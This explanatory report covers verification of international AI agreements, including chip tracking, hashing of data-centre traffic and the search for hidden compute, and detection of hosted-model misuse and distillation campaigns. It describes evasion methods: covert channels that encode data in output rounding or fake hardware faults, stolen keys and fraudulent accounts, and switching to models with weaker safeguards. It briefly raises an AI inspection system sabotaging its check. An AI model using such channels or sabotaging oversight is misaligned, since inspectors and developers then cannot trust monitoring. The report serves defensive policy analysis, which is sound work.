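States that agree to limit AI development will want evidence that holds up even if the other side tries hard to fake it. A company that lies to its auditor risks a fine or a lawsuit, but a government that lies to another government's inspectors faces no court that can impose such penalties, and it can order its companies to help with the lie.

Checking an agreement between states involves two tasks, which Parshall (2026) calls correctness and completeness in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. The first is to confirm that the chips a state has declared do what their owners say, and the second is to confirm that the state has declared every chip that could train a model.

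Inspectors can confirm that a state's declaration is correct without learning whether it is complete. If a state declares a million chips and keeps another 20,000 in an unlisted building, a random sample of the declared chips will never include a hidden one. Parshall estimates that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running continuously for two years could train a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in California's and New York's laws.

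A state can hide a weapons programme from inspectors who regularly visit its declared sites, as Iraq did in the 1980s. Nuclear inspectors reported nothing wrong there and discovered the secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Checking what declared chips did

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check declared chips that later proposals still draw on. It works in four steps:

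1. Governments track every AI chip from the factory, so inspectors know which chips each owner should have.
2. At random moments, software built into the chip briefly freezes it and copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip records a hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from data. Anyone who has the data can recompute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the data.
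3. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. The owner must match each hash to a transcript, and a partial rerun of the training tests whether that transcript would really have produced those weights.

The copies have to be made at random times because an owner that knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one. Inspectors have to handle the chips because somebody with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, and most such attacks leave damage that an inspector would notice. An owner that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre could send the selected servers to a neutral site.

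The number of inspections needed depends on how large a share of the chips a forbidden run would use. A run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year at full speed. If the owner has 100,000 of these chips, inspecting about 60 a year gives a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end. If the owner has 10 million, the same chance would take about 6,000 inspections a year.

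Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 operations across 10 million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. But detecting smaller runs takes proportionally more inspections. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the work would require about 1,400 inspectors after one year and 8,400 after two. The world also now has about twice as many AI chips as Shavit assumed.

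Shavit acknowledged other gaps. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, which no reliable method could distinguish from AI training, so some chips would need an exemption. The guarantee would therefore cover only the chips an owner agreed to put under monitoring.

Since 2023, researchers have added ways to check declared chips that rely less on the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the methods into those on the chip, those outside it and those that depend on people. A state that wants to cheat would then have to defeat several of them at once:

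| Method | What it can show | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Which chips the state admits to having | Leave some off the list |
| Physical inspection | The declared chips are there and nobody has altered them | Restrict access or delay the visit |
| Reporting by the chip | What was in its memory at random moments | Tamper with the chip in a way inspectors miss |
| Recording network traffic | What data entered and left the site | Hide messages in ordinary traffic, or use another channel |
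| Recomputing sampled work | The declared job really gives the recorded result | Exploit the small differences between two runs of the same job |

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Reporting by the chip only works if both sides trust the chip. A state with enough skill could sabotage a chip during design or manufacture, and no single check reliably rules this out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore move the recording to the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. They reason that a secret job is of little use to its owner if the results can't get out.

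The proposed device computes a hash of each group of data packets that enters or leaves the data centre. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the data centre's operator keeps the data. Both sides record when each hash arrived. Later, the inspectors pick a hash, and the operator sends the matching prompts and outputs to a secure facility. The facility reruns the work and checks whether it produces the same hash, without showing the data to the inspectors. This is one way to address the old problem that inspections can reveal too much to a rival.

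The two sides can rely on different processors. The inspectors trust the one that computes the hashes. The operator may worry that this processor will leak secrets, for example by slightly varying when it sends each hash, so the operator supplies a second device that releases the hashes on a fixed schedule. The inspectors may then worry that the operator's device changes the hashes. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light in two, settle both worries by giving each side a copy of what the other's device sent.

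Packets also carry some values that must be unpredictable, such as the numbers that identify a connection. If one side chose these values, it could use them to send coded messages. So each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Neither side can control the result, and both can check that the device used it.

The hashes could still reveal a model's output if each one covered very little data. A language model has a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, inspectors could compute all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and use them to look up each token the model produced. Computing each hash over a hundred packets solves this.

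If the operator passes enough of these checks, inspectors can be confident that its declared work accounts for the traffic. When 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Passing the checks doesn't show that the agreement allowed the declared work. It also doesn't directly rule out a secret job inside the data centre, which would take further checks on how busy the chips were.

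Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much, and they estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips serving customers could send out about 300 gigabits a second. They point out that stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components at these speeds. Even with very wasteful record-keeping, storing a year of data would cost the operator about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The main doubt is whether the whole system would survive a determined attack, which nobody has tested.

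Some information would still leak. Two runs of the same model can differ slightly because of rounding, so the facility has to accept outputs that don't match exactly. An operator could choose among the acceptable outputs to encode a message, at about 0.1 bits per token. Even at that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips could in the worst case leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a very large model in under three days. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a model's outputs exactly repeatable, and requiring operators to use something like it could prevent most of this leakage.

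An operator could also send signals by pretending that hardware had failed partway through an answer. This would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, too few to copy a model. But a 3,000-character page could be sent in 24 days, or sooner with compression, and a page may be enough to describe a better training method.

Cankaya and colleagues leave several problems to others. Their device would not detect signals sent by radio, through power cables or as heat, so somebody has to monitor the building too. It also doesn't limit hidden messages going into the data centre. They exclude undeclared compute from their scope.

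### Finding chips that nobody declared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement and ask which parts fail as violations require less compute. They think inspectors could control declared sites even if monitoring left some doubt, because they could cut the power as a last resort. They also think governments could track new chips, because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

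Koopmanschap and Barten expect checks on an agreement to fail first at finding hidden chips that already exist. Of about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it located the data centres of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for 200 hidden clusters of 5,000 chips each.

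How easily outsiders can see a cluster depends mostly on its size. These are Koopmanschap and Barten's judgments for sites that nobody has tried to hide:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual on a building this small | Good, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much lower |
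| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low, since nothing sets it apart |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study, in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but sites can be harder to find when a state tries to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

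Suppose a state hides 5,000 H100s. By Parshall's figures, each uses about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, and cooling adds about 60%, so the cluster draws 8 megawatts, as much as 6,700 American homes. Newer chips could do the same work with about 5 megawatts. Satellites can't reliably detect a cluster at either level.

At 40% of its maximum speed, this cluster would finish a training run of 10^25 operations in 58 days and one of 10^26 in 19 months. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The hidden developers would also need compute for experiments, so they couldn't match the whole research programme of a leading company. But a cluster that satellites would probably miss is big enough to matter, and it would become more useful every year as training methods improve.

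Electricity records might reveal much smaller sites. Parshall considers clusters of 16 H100s, which draw about 26 kilowatts. A home averages 1.2 kilowatts, so such a cluster would stand out on a residential meter. It would also be unusual on most business meters because it runs day and night. Among measured buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, fewer than 1% have such steady use.

An evader could instead put the cluster behind the meter of a larger business. If the host's electricity use could rise by a fifth without anyone noticing, many businesses could hide 16 chips. Parshall estimates that inspectors in the US could often find at least one site in a hidden network if they made roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the country's workplace safety inspectors make. To hide 20,000 chips, the host would have to use about 150 megawatts on average. The US has only about 50 such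 sites, mostly in heavily documented industries such as oil refining and steel.

A Canadian utility has done something similar. Around 2010, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at perhaps 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power flowing into each part of the grid with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This method finds only stolen power, so it would miss a hidden cluster whose operator paid for its electricity.

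Parshall is much more optimistic about finding small sites than Koopmanschap and Barten, largely because he is looking for private evaders in a country whose government and utilities want to find them. Under a treaty between rivals, the government itself may be hiding the chips. It could withhold or falsify the electricity records, or build its own power plant, which Parshall leaves out of his analysis. His method would help a state police its own companies, but it would give a foreign rival much less assurance.

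Tracking the construction of a data centre may be more useful than looking for the finished site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. In most coastal waters, its heat would disperse before satellites could detect it. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres of the cluster to hear it, usually inside the state's territorial waters, and any hum they picked up could equally come from a wind farm or a pumping station.

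Building it secretly would be much harder. Only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables, and monitors can follow them by satellite. Repairs would also be difficult because technicians could not easily reach the chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have a fault every half hour. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to use a mine with its own power supply, or a building that looks like an ordinary factory. Monitors would also miss any site that a state had finished before the agreement began.

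For clusters that satellites can't identify, inspectors would depend heavily on informants, purchase records and spying. There is little public information on how well these would work, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate it. They also don't cover consumer chips, legal obstacles, how the US and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after someone finds a violation.

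### Why research is harder to check than training

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how states could check compliance with a ban on some kinds of research, because limits on large training runs alone would build up an overhang. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence.

Research needs much less hardware than training a frontier model. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the improved methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s draw about 13 kilowatts, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. A draft treaty he co-wrote would not require owners to register fewer than 16 H100s. The result of the research may be a few lines of code or an idea in somebody's head.

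Small experiments have limits, however, because many methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, and some of the most important improvements help mainly at large scale. A secret research group would therefore eventually want a big cluster, either to test its ideas or to use them. If inspectors review the code of every training run on large declared clusters, they might notice an unpublished method, so in this case checking declared sites does help against hidden work. It would not stop the group from storing its methods until the agreement ended, or from using them on a large cluster that inspectors had failed to find.

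Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking an agreement. Eight are for detecting secret projects, 12 for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how declared chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to detect secret projects. A treaty could offer whistleblowers rewards, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

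The value of a whistleblower scheme depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose 200 people work on a project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is optimistic if the state picks loyal staff and threatens their relatives. Automation would reduce the number of people who know. Today a secret project needs skilled researchers, of whom the world has perhaps tens of thousands, but if AI can do the research, the project may need little more than chips and a few people to look after them.

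Inspectors could also interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff. It also lets them inspect any site in a member state at short notice, and the state has no right to refuse. No member has ever asked for such an inspection, so including the right in a treaty doesn't mean that governments will be willing to use it.

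At declared companies, an AI system could read all the code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only whether it had found forbidden work. This would protect trade secrets better than giving foreign inspectors the code. But the inspectors would have to know that the company had submitted everything and that nobody had tricked the system, and they would have to trust the system not to sabotage the check. Full-time inspectors on site could help, as they do at every American nuclear power plant. Companies could also have several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way.

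Scher guesses that outlawing this research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors tend to obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. If he is right, the law would stop most of the research, and inspectors would mainly be looking for states and a few determined people. He also warns that governments could misuse monitoring of researchers to suppress legitimate work or political opponents. This is a serious drawback, and the checks might still miss a small secret laboratory.

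### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The IAEA knows how much missing material it needs to detect and how quickly. It defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material is unirradiated, the agency aims to detect the loss of that amount within a month. Inspectors can also weigh and measure the material.

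A compute threshold is the nearest AI equivalent of a significant quantity, but people who want a treaty don't agree on one. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals to cap the size of a training run, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. Any threshold would also go out of date, because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls over time, perhaps sixfold a year. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little. If it fell sixfold a year, 8 kilograms would become 1.3 kilograms after one year and about 220 grams after two.

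The parties could set a deadline for detection. Shavit's inspection numbers are based on catching a run within 30 days of its end, while Parshall allows two years to find a hidden network. Two years may be much too long, because in Gan's example of a pause, a follower that cheated would overtake the leader in 12 months. The IAEA bases its deadlines on how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into a weapon, and an AI agreement could start from how long a hidden cluster would need to train a dangerous model. But that time keeps shrinking, and a late discovery is less useful for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can take it back, but once somebody has trained a model, they can copy its weights to any number of places, and nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

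Chips are the best counterpart to the nuclear material. They are physical objects with serial numbers, and very few factories can make them. However, nearly all of them do ordinary commercial work, so a large stock of them is not suspicious the way highly enriched uranium would be. Weights and research methods have no useful physical equivalent. An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA could therefore work reasonably well for large training runs on chips it knew about, but rather badly for small-scale research.

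### What governments have agreed so far

The US and China discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They held their first formal AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" here is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI.

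ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. The two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the countries will speed up work on military crisis communications. The quoted terms don't limit AI development, require declarations, or give either side a right to inspect anything.

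The incident channel could still be useful. If an unintended attack like the one by OpenAI's agents in July crossed a border, a quick explanation might persuade the other government that it was an accident. But each government would decide what to report, and the other could not independently check the explanation.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America.

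Britain wants a broader agreement. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among its proposed contents. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will pursue common international standards before introducing its own AI law. Of everything in these plans, the independent checks are closest to verification, but the compact is still a proposal, and no international verification regime for AI exists as of early December 2026.

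Governments could try some of the methods before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls as a test, with video inspections of data centres abroad and audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. The US has some leverage because it can refuse to sell more chips to a buyer that won't cooperate, but this doesn't help with chips that China makes for itself.

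## Detecting misuse of AI models

Detailed measurement should have its best chance of exposing wrongdoing when people misuse a hosted model, which runs on its developer's own computers. A state can keep inspectors out of a hidden data centre, whereas someone using a hosted model has to send every request to a company that wants to stop misuse. Developers catch a good deal of misuse, but they have to find it among a huge amount of ordinary use, and they can't see what people do with a model that runs elsewhere.

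### Where misuse leaves a trace

Someone who uses AI for a fraud or a cyberattack may leave records in several places, and no single organisation holds them all:

| Point | Who can see it | What may look wrong | What usually stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Developer or reseller | Many new accounts with similar details | What the customer plans to do |
| Payment | Developer, card company | A stolen card, or one payer behind many accounts | What the money is for |
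| Requests to a hosted model | Developer | A request for help with an attack, or the same instruction from many accounts | Whether a request with innocent uses is innocent |
| Rented compute | Cloud provider | A customer with no clear business renting many chips | What the chips are doing |
| Effects in the world | Victims, security companies, journalists | Break-ins, fake websites, missing money | Whether the culprit used AI, and whose |

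Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that a social media company usually notices a propaganda campaign once its posts are circulating, while an AI developer may see it earlier, when the operators are choosing targets and drafting the posts. Once the campaign is live, Anthropic depends on outsiders to learn what happened. Outsiders can also notice an operation before Anthropic does. For example, Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group.

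### From a flag to a ban

Usage monitoring usually starts with a classifier, an automated system that separates suspicious requests from harmless ones. It can block an answer, send the request to a weaker model, or flag the conversation for a second system or a person to read in context. If the conversation still looks suspicious, investigators examine the account's payments, network addresses and timing, and look for other accounts that share them. The company may then ask for proof of identity, ban the accounts or inform the authorities. Anthropic tries to trace linked accounts to one organisation, because an operator can easily replace accounts banned one at a time.

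When misuse is rare, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a billion conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 950 harmful conversations and about a million innocent ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

Now add a second check that makes its mistakes independently of the first. Say it confirms 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent ones. (These figures are invented too.)

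| | Harmful conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Harmful conversations missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 950 | About 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| Classifier and second check | 855 | About 10,000 | 145 | 8% |

If a person needs ten minutes to review each flag, adding the second stage cuts the work from about 93 person-years to one. But the company then misses almost three times as many harmful conversations as with the classifier alone, and its staff still read about 10,000 innocent ones, some of which will be about illnesses, legal trouble or unpublished research.

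The two checks may also make the same mistakes. For example, a virologist's questions can look suspicious to both. If the second check wrongly confirmed 30% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 300,000 false alarms would remain.

Developers can also look at whole accounts. Suppose each account has 100 conversations, and the 1,000 harmful ones come from 100 accounts with ten each. If a developer uses only the first classifier and investigates only accounts with at least three flags, it will investigate nearly all of the 100 harmful accounts and about 1,500 innocent ones, so about one investigation in 16 will find real misuse. In practice the share would be lower, because security researchers and biologists would trigger the classifier repeatedly. The rule also gives harmful users a reason to spread their work over many accounts.

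The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. A classifier that wrongly refuses one request in a thousand is annoying but tolerable, while banning a million innocent customers or reporting them to the police would be disastrous. Companies can therefore let a classifier refuse requests on its own while requiring much better evidence for a ban.

Anthropic sets its biology classifiers more strictly for its stronger models because capability tests can no longer rule out that those models could give dangerous help. These classifiers cover only what Anthropic designed them to block. In two cases, they mostly did not block research on new toxins, since the same work could lead to painkillers. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can both allow such research and prevent its misuse, because a classifier can't reliably tell what the user intends. Anthropic wants to offer these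 abilities only to users it has vetted.

### What developers' threat reports show

Developers voluntarily publish threat reports about misuse they have stopped, though some laws require them to disclose serious incidents. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Several campaigns ran for weeks on stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model and bill its account. One French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, tracking 42 targets and getting into at least 14. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used a single stolen key for about three weeks. In another attack, they went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic reports how long these campaigns lasted but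 not when it first noticed them. Monitoring that takes weeks to detect a campaign will usually be too late to protect the first victims, though it can still protect later ones.

Anthropic detected another case immediately but could not end it. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve access to AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator was back within days. The platform also sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and the same research could help develop a vaccine.

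A classifier that reads one conversation at a time is unlikely to catch some misuse, because no single conversation reveals it. For example, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps whose supposedly human members were mostly AI. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and nothing in an individual conversation showed that customers thought they were paying to talk to a person.

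An advertising company in France used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic says it stopped this network early, which here means before the sites had found an audience. Few real people seem to have read the articles, but the sites were probably several months old by then, because the company had registered them in mid-2025.

OpenAI's reports describe similar operations. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts uncovered a fake think tank with an index that favoured Russia. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the Russians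 ran a research centre whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The staff wrote much of what the centre published, so a search for AI-written text would have missed most of it. The reports also cover commercial fraud. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, OpenAI banned the accounts of a Cambodian operation that ran romance and investment scams, and blocked it from registering new ones.

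These reports are good evidence that monitoring catches real misuse, but they don't show what share it catches. The companies choose the cases, and they can't report what they never noticed. They could estimate the share by comparing two ways of finding misuse. Suppose a company's own monitoring finds 60 operations in a year and outside tips identify 20, of which its monitoring had already found 15. Its monitoring then seems to catch about 75% of operations, which would mean there were about 80 in all. The true total could easily be higher, because outsiders tend to notice the same conspicuous operations that monitoring catches.

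### Checking who the customers are

Banks have to confirm who their customers are, and governments could require the same of companies that sell AI or rent out chips. Anthropic already asks some users for identification when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale of its service, and bans those who fail the check. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

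Checks by cloud providers would cover people who rent chips to run a model themselves and so never deal with its developer. The records could also help inspectors find undeclared compute. The checks are less useful against ordinary misuse. A single server with eight AI chips can run many capable open-weight models, and many honest businesses rent that much. To find out what a customer is doing with the server, the provider would have to inspect the customer's work, and most customers use cloud services on the understanding that providers won't do this.

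Identity checks also fail, as Anthropic's cases show. When a criminal uses a stolen key, the account belongs to an honest company that would pass any check. One Russian-speaking group mass-produced verified accounts at online exchanges and marketplaces, and hijacked other people's identity checks. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models without disclosing who owned the company. A provider would have learned very little by confirming the shell company's registration.

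These checks still make misuse harder. A banned operator who needs only a new email address will be back the same day, but one who needs a new company, bank account and director may take weeks, and setting up each of those creates another record.

### Sharing warnings between companies

The dating studio used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third to make profile pictures. None of the three providers could see the whole scheme. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four developers each investigate an account after three flags, and an attacker sends each of them two harmful requests, all of which are flagged. None of the developers will investigate, but a company that saw all eight requests would.

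Anthropic told the other providers what it had found, and told Apple and Google how the apps had avoided their reviews. It also published web domains and a network address the studio had used. Companies can share such information fairly easily because it identifies an operator's equipment without revealing what customers wrote. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also coordinate against unauthorised distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

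Sharing conversations would help investigators more, but it is much harder. Privacy laws and customer contracts limit what a company may pass on. Competition law makes rivals wary of deciding together whom to refuse. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, since a warning can reveal who their customers are or which safeguard failed. If they all act on one company's warning, a single mistake could cut an innocent customer off from every leading model. It would be sensible for each company to check its own records after a warning rather than ban a customer on the warning alone.

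### Detecting large-scale distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company distills a rival's model in violation of the rival's terms of service. Any single request may look like an ordinary homework or programming question, so the evidence comes from patterns across accounts.

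In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. In a later case, Anthropic found Moonshot passing almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 accounts. The average account sent fewer than six requests a day, too few for a limit on use per account to catch.

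Anthropic's September report gives these totals for 2026:

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
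| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Anthropic identified these campaigns from signs that accounts belonged to the same reseller network, and used classifiers built to recognise attempts to extract a model's reasoning. Its bans had a limited effect because when it closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which shows how hard it can be to tell whose traffic a shared network is carrying.

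The US government made the accusation official on 8 September, when *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They advised developers to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, subscriptions used far more than one person would need, and patterns that appear only when several providers compare records.

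The agencies also suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to know. This objection is serious because monitoring produces many false alarms, and customers who don't know their answers were altered can't appeal, as they could if they lost their accounts.

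China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) of the state-run *Global Times* quote the ministry's spokesperson describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry accused the US of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complain that the agencies published no evidence.

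They have reason to question the evidence, because the advisory names models and dates but doesn't include records that an outsider could check. At least one detail also looks wrong. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. Anthropic's counts are more detailed, but it competes with the companies it accuses. Unlike the government's list, Anthropic's includes Xiaomi and SenseTime and leaves out StepFun. The two lists share five companies, so the broad accusation is probably right. An independent evaluator with access to the logs could check who sent the traffic, much as METR examined Anthropic's research data.

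People who accept that the campaigns happened still disagree about how much they matter. The US agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Just Security reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, also called it only part of the reason. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argues in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that abilities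 built through distillation may not last as detection improves.

The number of exchanges shows how much text a company collected, but not how much that text improved its models. A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the collected answers and one without, and compare them. Only a company with the data could run that test at full scale. The result matters for pacing, because in Gan's model of a pause, copying the leader accounts for about four-fifths of a follower's early progress. If Chinese developers are catching up mostly through distillation, blocking it would give a leader that slowed down much more time. If distillation is a minor factor, they would keep catching up anyway.

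### What developers cannot see

Developers can't monitor downloaded copies of open-weight models, and anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards by training it further. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best hosted ones, so monitoring a hosted model can keep a dangerous ability from a determined user for perhaps that long. Monitoring is more effective against people who lack the skill to run a model themselves, or who need the best one.

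Some hosted use is almost as hard to examine. Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer does not keep a customer's conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but the virology platform used such a service to hide what its users were writing, and they continued to reach Claude that way after the bans. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer loses the history that investigators need to connect requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic now argues that basic data retention is necessary for advanced biology. It could limit the requirement to that field or delete the records after a few weeks, though deleting them that soon would also hide slow campaigns.

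Users can also look for the provider with the weakest safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, but the model's safeguards hindered this. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu may still have got much of what it wanted, even though Anthropic's monitoring of Fable worked.

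### Measures that don't depend on watching users

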